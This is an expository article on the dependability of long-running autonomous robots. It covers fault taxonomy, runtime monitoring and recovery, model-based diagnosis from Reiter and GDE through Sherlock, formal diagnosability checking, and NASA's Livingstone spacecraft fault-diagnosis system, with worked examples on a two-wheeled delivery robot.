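# Dependability of long-term autonomous robots: hardware faults, behavioural failures and missing knowledge

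## What dependability means for a robot that runs for months

Dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. For robots it matters most in long-term autonomy, which is operation for weeks or longer without expert intervention. A robot working alone for that long has to deal with worn parts, software defects, actions that fail and surroundings that its designers never described to it. Research on how it might do so draws on fault-tolerant computing, which began as a way to cope with the unreliable components of the first electronic computers, and on methods from artificial intelligence for reasoning about causes.

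Some robots have lasted for years. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) surveys long-running systems, including NASA's Opportunity rover, by then past its 5,000th day on Mars, and an ocean glider that covered 7,400 km in 221 days. But scientists on Earth refined the rover's schedule every day, and a glider is a simple, low-powered machine. Robots that work among people have had shorter runs, and the longest uninterrupted ones in the survey were 28 days, by the European research project STRANDS, and 13 days, by the robotics company Willow Garage.

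### Why a month differs from a demonstration

Long runs differ from short demonstrations partly because rare faults have more time to occur. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 500 operating hours, at a constant rate. The chance of it occurring at least once in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/500), which is 0.2% for a one-hour demonstration and 74% for 28 days (672 hours). A robot subject to ten independent faults of this kind still has a 98% chance of completing the demonstration without one, but it should expect about 13 over the 28 days.

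The constant failure rate is a simplification. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) describes a rate that typically falls, levels off, then rises again. A demonstration covers only one point on that curve, usually before parts start to wear out. The robot maker Figure ran its Figure 02 humanoid daily for six months at BMW, with a target of zero human interventions, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. After more than 1,250 operating hours, the company had learned that the forearm was the robot's top hardware failure point, which an afternoon of loading parts would probably not have revealed. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* attributes this to the forearm's tight packaging, three degrees of freedom and heat.

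Software can also degrade as it runs. Engineers call it software aging when a program gradually accumulates problems such as leaked memory, files it never unlocks or rounding errors. A leak of one megabyte a minute uses 60 megabytes in an hour, which nobody notices, and about 40 gigabytes in 28 days, which will stop most robots. Sensor errors add up in the same way. If a gyroscope reads 0.01 degrees per second while the robot stands still, and nothing corrects it, the robot's estimate of its heading is 36 degrees out after an hour.

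A robot that runs for months may also have nobody nearby to help when it fails. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital, where no technician is present all the time. Each robot carried a "black box", a data logger with its own power supply, so that a technician elsewhere could work out what had happened. The logger helps explain a failure, but somebody may still have to go to the robot to fix it, for example to plug a cable back in.

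The surroundings also change while the robot runs. Kunze and colleagues point out that for a fully modelled robot in a known, static environment, long-term autonomy only requires keeping the machine operational. Outside that case, people move furniture, seasons change how places look, new objects appear and users want different tasks done, and any of these changes can stop a robot without damaging its hardware.

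### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary for dependability comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A system's total state includes its stored data and physical condition, and an error is the part of that state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, when it becomes active.

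A hypothetical but ordinary software defect illustrates the chain. A hospital robot stamps each laser scan with the number of milliseconds since start-up, which a programmer stored as a signed 32-bit integer. The largest value such an integer can hold is 2,147,483,647, and that many milliseconds is a little under 24.9 days. The fault is in the code from the start but stays dormant until the count exceeds that limit.

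On the 25th day the count overflows and jumps to a large negative value. The fault is now active, and the false timestamp is an error. The localisation software, which estimates where the robot is, discards any scan older than the last one it used. Every new scan now appears older, so the software discards them all and estimates position from wheel rotation alone. This causes a position error that grows from centimetres to metres. Nobody watching the robot can see anything wrong until it delivers a blood sample to the wrong door, which is the failure. A 13-day trial would have ended before the count overflowed.

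The chain also continues from one system to the next. The laser software's false timestamp is a failure of that component and an external fault for the localisation software, just as the misplaced blood sample is a failure of the robot and an external fault for the laboratory. The chain has no natural beginning, since one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake. Avižienis and colleagues say that the concept of a fault serves to stop this search for earlier causes, and that what counts as the fault depends on the observer. A maintenance technician might blame the software version, while a developer might blame the integer type.

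The overflow can be reproduced by waiting long enough, but Avižienis and colleagues hold that most development faults remaining in large software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are very hard to trigger again on purpose. A month of unattended work gives a robot many chances to run into such combinations but leaves a poor record of what they were.

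A robot that sometimes fails can still be dependable under the same authors' second definition, which requires a system to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They divide dependability into five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is its continuity. A robot that crashes every hour and restarts within a minute has an availability of about 98% but poor reliability, which may be fine for mopping a floor but useless for carrying a patient. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system, such as a half-written map, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification. These attributes can conflict, since a robot that stops whenever it is uncertain is safer but less available.

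The taxonomy also groups the means of attaining dependability under four headings, and the overflow gives each of them something to do:

- Fault prevention keeps faults out, for instance through a coding rule that requires 64-bit time values.
- Fault tolerance avoids failure although a fault is present, for instance by stopping deliveries when no laser scan has contributed to the position estimate for a minute.
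- Fault removal finds and corrects faults, for instance with a test that starts the counter just below its limit.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do.

Fault prevention, removal and forecasting are mostly done by engineers, so a robot operating without them relies mainly on fault tolerance. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance because maintenance involves an external agent, such as a repairman or a remote reload of software.

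### Three kinds of trouble

In *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022) say that a robot in long-term use should handle hardware and software faults, problems in its behaviours, and missing knowledge. A door on the way to a hospital ward can illustrate all three.

If a cable to a wheel sensor works loose as a robot approaches a door, the robot has a hardware fault. A behavioural failure is an action that runs as programmed on working parts but does not achieve its intended effect, as when the robot pushes a swing door and it falls shut again before the robot is through. Missing knowledge is a fact, an action effect or a kind of event that matters to the task but is absent from the robot's model or wrong in it. A robot whose model does not allow for locks lacks such knowledge when the caretaker has locked the door for the night.

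The three categories overlap. Under the 2004 definitions, an omission in the description of the robot's environment is also a fault, in the specification. A behavioural failure is an effect, and its cause may be missing knowledge, for example if the spring on a door is stronger than the programmer assumed. The division is still useful because the categories need different remedies, and the wrong remedy achieves nothing. A robot can work around a broken sensor, push the door in another way, or learn about locks.

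The robot's data can look the same for all three days at the door. The software commanded a motion, the position estimate stopped short of the ward, a time limit passed, and the log recorded "goal not reached". The taxonomy calls errors similar when the detection mechanisms in use cannot tell them apart. Independent faults usually produce distinct errors, but Avižienis and colleagues note that they can produce similar ones, and single out omissions. More sensors would help with the loose cable. They would help less with the lock, because a heavy door and a locked door can both fail to move, and a robot with no concept of locks can only conclude that the door is heavy.

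A real case from November 2026 is just as ambiguous. The Chinese company Agibot put six humanoid robots to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store, where they completed 1,730 tasks. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), the cleaning robot came upon a full trash can during the night, left its route and ran out of the store. A faulty camera, a broken emptying routine or the lack of any provision for a full can could each have caused this. The last seems most likely, since a full trash can is not a malfunction, but the robot's exit alone is not enough to identify the cause. TechSpot also notes that the press report it drew on does not specify whether any of the robots needed maintenance or human help during the shift.

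### Detection, diagnosis, recovery and verification

To survive such trouble, a robot must notice that something is wrong, find the cause, restore useful operation and check that the fix worked.

Detection usually begins with simple monitors. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot whose monitors track processor, memory and network load, as well as clock differences between its computers. They also check whether each software process responds and publishes data at roughly the expected rate. Other monitors check the localisation and navigation systems. Each monitor has a warning range and an error range, and a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions, selects a fixed reaction to each error case.

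An undetected error spreads, as the false timestamps did. Checks on whether a program is running would have missed them, because the laser software kept publishing at the proper rate. A check on localisation itself would have been more likely to catch the problem. This gap matters in practice because roboticists in *Results of the Survey* (2017) traced system failures to coordination, deployment or configuration more often than to crashes inside a component.

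Monitors also raise false alarms, and these too add up over a long run. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will almost never interrupt a one-hour demonstration. Over 28 days it performs about 2.4 million checks and interrupts a healthy robot two or three times. Loosening the threshold reduces these interruptions but causes the monitor to miss more real errors.

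Designers are most tempted to leave out the diagnosis step, because restarting everything so often works. A restart would work on the overflow. The counter would return to zero, the localisation software would accept scans again, and the fault would lie dormant for another 24.9 days. A restart does nothing for the loose cable, and a robot without diagnosis may keep restarting until its battery is flat. Even then, retrying provides some information, because an error that returns after a retry was probably not caused by a passing disturbance.

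An alarm can also come from a component other than the faulty one. Mitrevski and colleagues warn that if a component has unmodelled or incorrectly modelled states, its faults may spread to other components. Their prototype for the hospital robots therefore used hand-written rules to combine symptoms. Errors at initialisation together with a freely rotating wheel indicated a broken motor, while a driver that shut down during initialisation indicated a short circuit. Model-based diagnosis, which dates from 1987, instead derives such conclusions from an explicit model of the system.

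A robot that can detect and diagnose faults but cannot recover from them can at best stop safely and wait. The European robotics roadmap that Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner cite grades dependability from 0 to 7, with "fails safe" at level 2, failure recovery at level 3 and graceful degradation, or continuing at reduced performance, at level 4. Computer systems can clear an error in three ways: rollback to a saved earlier state, compensation from redundant information, and rollforward to a new state free of detected errors. Rollback works better in software than in the physical world, where restoring a saved state cannot undo a coffee spill. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) relied on monitoring and on restarting parts of the system on demand, but its robots could not handle a failed PC component or subtle network problems.

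After a repair, the robot can check that the remedy worked by repeating a small part of the failed action, such as driving one metre, and comparing the result with a measurement that does not depend on the repaired part. Without this check, a wrong diagnosis goes unnoticed until the next failure, and so does any new fault that the remedy introduced. Redundancy can also hide faults. If a second sensor takes over from a dead one and the failure is not reported, service continues and nobody learns that the robot no longer has a spare. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such masking can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, which is why practical systems combine it with error detection.

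A robot needs a very reliable loop to run for a month without help. A mechanism's coverage is the probability that it works, given that a fault has occurred. If the loop's coverage is 95% and 20 independent faults occur in a month, the robot has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting through the month without help. Raising the coverage to 99% increases that chance to about 82%. These figures also assume that the faults are of the kinds the designers had in mind. When the faults that occur differ from those the design assumed, the 2004 taxonomy classes the problem separately, as a lack of fault assumption coverage. The locked door is an example, because a robot may execute every step of its loop correctly and still choose the best explanation from a list that does not contain the true one.

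### A two-wheeled example

Checking one measurement against another does not take elaborate equipment. Consider a small delivery robot with two driven wheels 0.5 m apart. An encoder, which is a wheel-speed sensor, sits on each wheel and gives the speeds v_L on the left and v_R on the right. As long as neither wheel slips, the robot's forward speed is

v = (v_L + v_R) / 2

and its turning rate, in radians per second and positive to the left, is

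ω = (v_R − v_L) / 0.5.

With the left wheel at 0.4 m/s and the right at 0.6 m/s, the robot moves forward at 0.5 m/s while turning left at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second.

The robot also carries a gyroscope, which measures its turning rate directly but not its forward speed. Its laser scanner measures the distances to walls and furniture many times a second. Software compares each scan with the previous one to compute how far the robot has moved and turned, without using the wheels or the gyroscope. The robot therefore has three sources for its turning rate and two for its forward speed. These sources agree to within measurement noise when everything works, the wheels grip and the scanner has enough fixed surfaces in view. In the curve just described, all three give a turning rate of 0.4 radians per second, and the encoders and the laser both give a forward speed of 0.5 m/s.

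## Finding faulty parts by reasoning from a model, 1987 to 1996

Suppose the delivery robot is partway round a bend and both wheel encoders read 0.5 m/s. Equal wheel speeds would mean the robot is driving straight, but the gyroscope and the laser scanner both show it turning at 0.4 radians per second. The robot has to work out what is wrong from these readings alone.

### Rules written from experience

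Early diagnostic programs encoded the rules of thumb of human experts, so one would have needed a rule for this situation. The classic example, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. A rule for the robot might be that if the gyroscope detects a turn and the encoders do not, the gyroscope has drifted. That is often true, but here the laser also detects a turn. A programmer could add an exception for this case and another for empty halls, where the laser has nothing to measure against, but would probably never cover every case.

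Rules work well for faults that somebody has already met, like the broken motors and short circuits on the hospital robots. They are harder to write for new devices because, as Lucas (1997) points out in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, nobody has experience of the faults of a device that has just left the factory. Combinations of faults are harder still, because a robot with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of broken parts and 1,140 possible triples, and no technician will have seen more than a few of them. A programmer cannot predict the symptoms of a combination by adding up the symptoms of each fault, because one fault can hide another.

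Engineers do know how a new device should work, however, because they designed it. *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* describes an early attempt to apply that knowledge to digital electronics, using one language to describe how a circuit's parts connect and another to describe what each part does. A program with such a description can predict what a working circuit would do and look for the parts that could explain any difference from what the real circuit does.

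### Reiter's definition of a diagnosis

Reiter (1987) formalised this approach in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. The theory starts from a set of logical sentences about how the device works (the system description, or SD), a finite list of components that might be faulty, and a set of observations (OBS).

The sentences about components use a predicate AB, for "abnormal". One such sentence would be that if the left encoder is not abnormal, its reading equals the speed of the left wheel. There are similar sentences for the robot's other three sensors. The description includes the wheel formula, ω = (v_R − v_L) / 0.5, without any such condition, so the formula holds whichever components are broken.

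If the description, the observations and the assumption that every component is healthy contradict one another, something is broken. A diagnosis is then a set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent, and which has no smaller subset with the same property. In words, assuming that the components in Δ are faulty and all the others healthy removes the contradiction, and none of the accusations is superfluous. Without the second condition, "everything is broken" would nearly always be an acceptable answer. A minimal set in this sense need not be the smallest available. A device can have one diagnosis with a single component and another with two, provided neither contains the other.

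The definition does not describe how a faulty component behaves. An abnormal encoder may report anything, so the theory can find a broken part even if nobody foresaw how it would break.

Reiter computed diagnoses from conflicts, an idea from earlier work by Johan de Kleer. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given the description and the observations. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. If a proposed set of faulty components misses a conflict, every member of that conflict is assumed healthy, which is impossible. If the set hits every conflict, the remaining components contain no conflict, so they can all be healthy together.

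### The robot's four sensors

The turning rate calculated from the two encoders is (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0. The gyroscope reads 0.4, so {left encoder, right encoder, gyroscope} is a conflict. The laser also gives 0.4, so {left encoder, right encoder, laser} is another. The gyroscope and the laser agree, so {gyroscope, laser} is not a conflict.

Reiter's procedure grows a tree of possible accusations. It starts from any conflict, say the one with the gyroscope, and tries blaming each member in turn:

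- If the left encoder is faulty, the other three sensors are compatible, so {left encoder} is a diagnosis.
- If the right encoder is faulty, the other three are again compatible, so {right encoder} is a diagnosis.
- If the gyroscope is faulty, the encoders still contradict the laser, so one of those three must be faulty too. Adding either encoder is superfluous, because each encoder is already a diagnosis by itself. Adding the laser gives the last diagnosis, {gyroscope, laser}.

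This takes five consistency checks, whereas checking every subset of the four sensors would take 16. The tree grows level by level, so single faults appear before double ones. In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that the procedure as originally published could miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and supplied a revised version with a proof. No procedure can decide consistency for every set of first-order sentences, but the check is routine for linear equations like the robot's.

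The theory gives the robot three answers and no way to rank them. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, had independently arrived at the same account of conflicts and diagnoses, and they added probabilities. Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), assumes that components fail independently. The prior probability of a diagnosis is then the product of the fault probabilities of the components it blames and the health probabilities of all the others. If each sensor has a 0.01 chance of being faulty, the results are:

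| Minimal diagnosis | Prior probability | Share | What the robot is really doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left encoder | 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.009703 | 49.75% | Turning, with a forward speed of 0.4 m/s |
| Right encoder | 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.009703 | 49.75% | Turning, with a forward speed of 0.6 m/s |
| Gyroscope and laser | 0.01² × 0.99² ≈ 0.000098 | 0.50% | Driving straight at 0.5 m/s |

The shares compare only the minimal diagnoses. Larger sets of faulty parts, such as both encoders, also fit the readings, and counting all of them lowers each encoder's share to about 48.5%.

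The last column comes from a technique called constraint suspension, which Hamscher and Davis (1987) describe in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*. The program drops the rule for a suspected component, keeps the rules for all the others, and computes what that component must have been doing. If the left encoder is at fault, the right wheel's speed of 0.5 m/s and the turn of 0.4 imply that the left wheel is moving at 0.3 m/s, so the encoder is reading 0.2 m/s too high. If the right encoder is at fault, the right wheel is actually moving at 0.7 m/s and the encoder is reading 0.2 m/s too low.

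The 0.5% figure for the gyroscope and laser assumes that their faults are independent. If they share a power supply, one fault could corrupt both, and the true figure could be many times higher. De Kleer and Williams say that their method could be extended to dependent faults, but that this would require a lot of data. For a new robot, even the individual fault probabilities may be little more than guesses.

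### Choosing the next measurement

The two encoders are tied, so the robot needs more evidence. GDE chooses its next measurement by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the diagnosis still is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p runs over the probabilities of the remaining candidates. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, GDE works out the probable outcomes, the entropy each would leave, and the average of these. It then picks the measurement with the lowest average. It looks only one step ahead, because planning whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

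The robot's three diagnoses have an entropy of 1.04 bits, slightly more than one yes-or-no question can resolve. A second gyroscope would be expected to reduce this by only about 0.05 bits, because it would read 0.4 whichever encoder was faulty. It could only confirm or rule out the unlikely case in which the robot is driving straight. Measuring the robot's forward speed with the laser would be far more useful, because the speed should be 0.4 m/s if the left encoder is faulty and 0.6 m/s if the right one is. Either reading would leave only about 0.16 bits of entropy.

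If the laser reports 0.4 m/s, that speed and a turn of 0.4 put the left wheel at 0.3 m/s and the right wheel at 0.5. Only the right encoder's reading matches, which gives a new, smaller conflict, {left encoder, laser}. The conflict between the two encoders and the gyroscope remains. The left encoder is the only part in both conflicts, so it is now the only single-fault diagnosis. The other two minimal diagnoses are a faulty laser with a faulty right encoder, and a faulty laser with a faulty gyroscope. The left encoder has a share of 98% among the three.

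A reading of 0.5 m/s would have been harder to diagnose, because the laser would have contradicted each encoder separately and no single fault could have explained everything. Earlier model-based programs mostly assumed a single fault and looked for components common to all conflicts. They would have found none here, while GDE would have produced four possible pairs of faulty components.

A highly probable diagnosis can still be wrong, as one of de Kleer and Williams's examples shows. In their circuit, three multipliers feed two adders, and with the chosen inputs each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12. They made the middle multiplier's output 2 too low and the second adder's output 2 more than the sum of its inputs. The middle multiplier feeds both adders, so the first adder's output was 10, but in the second adder the faults cancelled and the output was the expected 12.

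With a prior fault probability of 0.01 for each component, GDE first rated the first adder and the two multipliers feeding it equally likely to be faulty. The second adder's output of 12 looked correct, which made a fault in the middle multiplier seem much less likely, although that multiplier was in fact broken. When the first multiplier's output also proved correct, the probability that the first adder alone was faulty rose to 94.2%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate approaches a threshold such as 0.9, but a technician who stopped there would have replaced a healthy adder. After two more measurements, GDE assigned a probability of 97.0% to the pair of components that were actually faulty. De Kleer and Williams recommend a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis is expensive, but for a robot, each extra measurement may mean driving a test manoeuvre.

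### Fault modes and the unknown mode

Because GDE allows a faulty part to do anything, it can consider faults that are physically impossible. De Kleer and Williams later gave the example of a light bulb. GDE treats a bulb as equally likely to burn out or to become permanently lit, even with its wires disconnected. An electrician would not spend time on the second possibility.

Programs before GDE often had fault models, which describe how particular parts break. Researchers gave these up because a fault missing from the models led to a wrong diagnosis. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) brought fault models back in Sherlock, a successor to GDE. Each component in Sherlock has several modes. A digital inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, may be good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0, or in an "unknown" mode. The unknown mode makes no predictions, so no observation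 can contradict it.

No measurement can rule out an unknown fault, but Sherlock gives more weight to modes that make correct predictions. After each measurement, a candidate that predicted the measured value keeps its full weight, and one that predicted a different value gets zero weight. A candidate that predicted nothing has its weight divided by the number of possible values, which is two for a digital signal. With each digital measurement it fails to predict, an unknown fault therefore loses half its weight relative to a known fault that predicted the value correctly.

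De Kleer and Williams tried this on three inverters in a row, A, B and C. They assumed that A and B usually fail stuck at 1 and C usually fails stuck at 0. An input of 0 gave an output of 0, which is wrong, and an input of 1 also gave 0, which is right. Sherlock then assigned a probability of 45% to B being stuck at 1, 45% to C being stuck at 0 and 5.6% to A being stuck at 0. Each inverter had a 1.4% chance of being in its unknown mode. If later measurements had ruled out the stuck modes, only the unknown modes would have remained, and Sherlock would still have identified the broken inverter. According to de Kleer and Williams, earlier programs in that situation either made useless measurements or gave up.

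Fault modes would also change the robot's odds. Suppose nine out of ten encoder faults are dead encoders, which always read zero. Both encoders read 0.5 m/s, so neither is dead, and only the remaining tenth of encoder faults could explain the readings. By the same arithmetic as in the table, each encoder's share falls to 47.6%, while the share for the gyroscope and laser rises from 0.5% to 4.8%.

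Reiter's theory requires only that a diagnosis not contradict the symptoms, but another tradition requires the diagnosis to explain them. Lucas calls this abductive diagnosis and traces it through medical programs, which reason from a list of diseases and their effects. It gives more informative answers when the list is good, but if the true cause is missing, it may produce no explanation or a wrong one that has the same effects. The unknown mode is a compromise between the two traditions, and it seems a sensible one for a robot that has to keep working in unfamiliar conditions.

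### How the candidates multiply

Each component may be healthy or faulty, so n components have 2^n possible combinations. The five-part circuit has 32, a robot with 20 parts has about a million, and one with 100 parts has about 10^30. GDE limits the number it has to store by keeping only the minimal candidates. If a fault in the left encoder explains the readings, so does any larger set of faults that includes it, and GDE does not need to list those sets. De Kleer and Williams report that one, two or three faults are usually enough to explain the symptoms. In practice, the computation then tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults, although the worst case is still exponential.

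This shortcut no longer works when the model includes fault modes. Assuming that a component is stuck at 1 leads to new predictions, so adding that assumption to an explanation that worked may produce a contradiction. The number of combinations also rises from 2^n to k^n for n components with k modes each. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits with 400 gates and four modes per gate, which have about 10^240 combinations.

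Sherlock managed this by considering very few candidates, starting with the most probable. It usually kept about five, ignored any less than a hundredth as probable as the best one, and could stop once the leading candidates held three quarters of the total probability. On the robot's original readings, such a search could stop at the two encoders without considering that the gyroscope and the laser might both be wrong. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, but a robot that runs for months will eventually have an improbable fault, so its software needs a way to resume the search when the probable repairs do not work.

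### What the model leaves out

Hamscher and Davis argued in 1987 that finding misbehaving components in simple, static devices was a solved problem. But most of the programs that did this shared troublesome assumptions, for example that components had no hidden state and that the description of how components affect one another was complete and correct.

Robots routinely violate these assumptions. GDE's version of the first excluded intermittent faults, in which a part changes its behaviour by itself, as a loose encoder cable does each time the robot crosses a door sill. GDE also had no method for handling imprecise values. Two healthy sensors on a real robot rarely agree exactly, so the designer has to decide how large a residual (the difference between a measured value and the model's prediction) should count as a contradiction. Setting this limit involves the same trade-off between false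 alarms and missed errors as setting a monitor's threshold.

An incomplete description is more serious, because the method gives no warning of it. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists whenever the system description and the observations are consistent when no component is assumed healthy. The robot always meets this condition because a broken sensor may report anything, so any readings can be attributed to some set of faulty sensors. A slipping wheel would explain the robot's original readings with all four sensors healthy, but the program would still diagnose a faulty encoder. Sherlock's unknown mode does not solve this, because it covers unknown behaviour of a listed component, not a cause missing from the list.

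De Kleer and Williams allow almost anything to count as a component, including a process or a step in an inference, so a designer could in principle list a robot's wheel formula as a possible fault alongside its gyroscope. But designers have to think of each such addition in advance, and each one multiplies the number of candidate diagnoses. Davis and Hamscher (1988), in *Model-Based Reasoning*, concluded that researchers understood reasonably well how to reason from a model, but did not know how to model complex devices or select the right model for a task. Hamscher, in *Model-Based Troubleshooting of Digital Systems*, found the same modelling problem even with circuit boards. Existing methods had not scaled up to complex circuits, partly because the usual circuit models left out things a human troubleshooter would consider important.

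### Faults that no reading can separate

Even a complete and correct model may not be enough to identify the faulty part, because two different faults can produce identical readings. Suppose the robot has only its encoder readings and its turning rate. No diagnosis program could then distinguish a left encoder that always reads 0.2 m/s too high from a right encoder that always reads 0.2 m/s too low, because both make the wheel formula underestimate the turning rate by 0.4 radians per second, at every speed and on every curve.

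Diagnosability means that the available observations are enough, in principle, to tell one condition from another. It depends on what the robot does as well as on its sensors. If the robot switches off its motors and stands still, a healthy encoder reads zero, so a nonzero reading identifies the faulty one.

Engineers can test for diagnosability before they build a system. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada, in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), define a critical pair as two possible histories of a system that have the same commands and sensor readings but end in conditions the operator needs to distinguish. They proved that two conditions are diagnosable exactly when no critical pair exists. The two biased encoders produce such a pair as long as the robot keeps moving and has no measurement of its forward speed.

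Cimatti and colleagues search for critical pairs by making two copies of the system's model and requiring both to receive the same commands and produce the same readings. Anything hidden, such as which part is broken, may differ between the copies. A model checker, a program that explores all the behaviours of a finite model, then determines whether one copy can reach the first condition while the other reaches the second. If so, the model checker produces the two histories, and the engineers can see which extra sensor or test would distinguish them.

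Unless the search is restricted, it finds critical pairs that do not matter. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of a small valve that opens a larger one. Nobody can know that the large valve is stuck until a command goes to the small valve, so demanding an immediate diagnosis would be unreasonable. The engineers therefore specify a context, which consists of the starting knowledge and the kinds of history to consider. They might require that the small valve has opened and closed at least once. They seldom know the right context at the outset, and in practice they refined it by examining the critical pairs that the model checker found.

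The largest test used a model of the propulsion system of NASA's experimental X-34 space vehicle. The model was written for Livingstone, the spacecraft diagnosis system that Williams and Nayak (1996) introduced in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*. It had about 800 variables, and the doubled version still had about 600 after simplification. Model checkers based on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas, had not produced a result after 24 hours. A model checker based on a satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, gave a result for every question in under two seconds.

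Cimatti and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether the model matched the real vehicle, so a clean result would have shown only that the faults in the model could be told apart. They still found a mistake in the model, which engineers had already tested repeatedly. While refining one of the properties, they noticed unexpected behaviour and traced it to a missing statement.

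## Model-based diagnosis in flight, 1996 to 2010

When Williams and Nayak introduced Livingstone in 1996, spacecraft already used fault protection to survive faults with very little diagnosis. Livingstone had to improve on fault protection to be worth flying.

### Thresholds, scripts and safe mode

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes fault protection on the spacecraft of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), such as the Saturn orbiter Cassini. A software monitor compares one measurement, such as a tank pressure, with a fixed threshold. Some monitors also count consecutive readings beyond the threshold, so that a brief disturbance does not set off an alarm. If the problem persists, the monitor starts a response, a list of commands that engineers wrote in advance.

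The most general response is safe mode. The spacecraft abandons its command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment, turns to an attitude where it will neither overheat nor freeze, and changes to a low-gain antenna, which needs less exact pointing. Then it waits for people on Earth to work out what happened. If the spacecraft loses contact, it uses a separate response to try to restore reception until a command from Earth arrives.

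According to Morgan, engineers should automate a response only where the ground team could not react in time. Cassini's signals, for example, took well over an hour to reach Earth, so if a valve had failed to close after the spacecraft pressurised its tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before anyone saw it rise. The designers also assume that faults come one at a time, so they treat any further alarm during a response as a symptom of the first fault.

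The satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1) has a typical battery monitor. It issues a warning when the charge drops below 85%, and starts switching off equipment when the charge is between 30% and 70% (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*). Such monitors are easy to write and inspect, and operators can disable them one at a time. For example, one EO-1 monitor trips if the satellite turns towards the Sun with its instrument covers open. Operators switch it off when they need to make that turn in the Earth's shadow, where the turn is harmless.

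A threshold alarm reveals little about the cause, however. If a shared power supply fails, every device that depends on it raises its own alarm, and the operators' screen lights up "like a Christmas tree", as Hayden and colleagues put it. A monitor also can't distinguish a broken device from a broken sensor. People have to work out the cause afterwards, which takes time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that NASA's probe Deep Space One went into a safe state on 6 May 1999 and that its team took about a week to recover it fully.

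### How Livingstone finds a fault and a way around it

Williams and Nayak wanted the spacecraft to diagnose a fault on its own and carry on. Their main example is Cassini's engine system, in which helium pushes fuel and oxidiser from two tanks into either of two engines. Latch valves along the pipes can open and close repeatedly. Pyro valves can change state only once, and firing one takes much more power than switching a latch valve. An accelerometer senses the thrust.

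Livingstone's model gives each component a set of modes. A valve may be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and each mode has constraints, such as no flow through a closed valve. The electronic driver that passes commands to a valve may be on, off, failed or "resettable", meaning it has hung but a reset would revive it. The model uses coarse values, such as low, normal or high for a pressure, and separate software sorts the raw sensor readings into these ranges.

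The model also describes how modes change. A component has one nominal transition, which is how it should respond to a command, and one or more failure transitions, each with a probability. This was an important addition to the earlier theory of diagnosis, which assumed a single set of readings from a device without memory. A valve has memory, because whether it is open now depends on the last command it carried out.

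After each command, Livingstone predicts what the sensors should show if every component made its nominal transition. If the readings contradict the prediction, it looks for the most probable combination of transitions that would not. For a combination τ and observations O, Bayes' rule gives

P(τ | O) ∝ P(O | τ) P(τ).

P(O | τ) is 0 if τ contradicts the readings and 1 if τ implies them. Williams and Nayak had no good way to estimate it when τ permits the readings but does not imply them, and said that this needed more research.

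Suppose the spacecraft commands a latch valve to open and the accelerometer shows no thrust. The driver may have hung, the valve may have stuck closed, or the accelerometer may have failed and be reading zero. If these faults have probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.001 (invented for this example) and only one has occurred, the chances that it is the driver, the valve or the accelerometer are about 77%, 15% and 8%.

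Livingstone then searches for the set of commands that would restore the goal, here thrust, using the fewest resources. For a hung driver, that is a reset followed by another command to open the valve. In Williams and Nayak's example, the left engine overheats and the spacecraft has to switch to the right engine. Several combinations of valves could supply it. Livingstone chooses to fire the two pyro valves leading to the right engine and open the remaining latch valves, because any other combination would use up more pyro valves. The commands must also work for every spacecraft state that Livingstone still rates as likely, so it can sometimes choose a good repair without identifying the exact fault.

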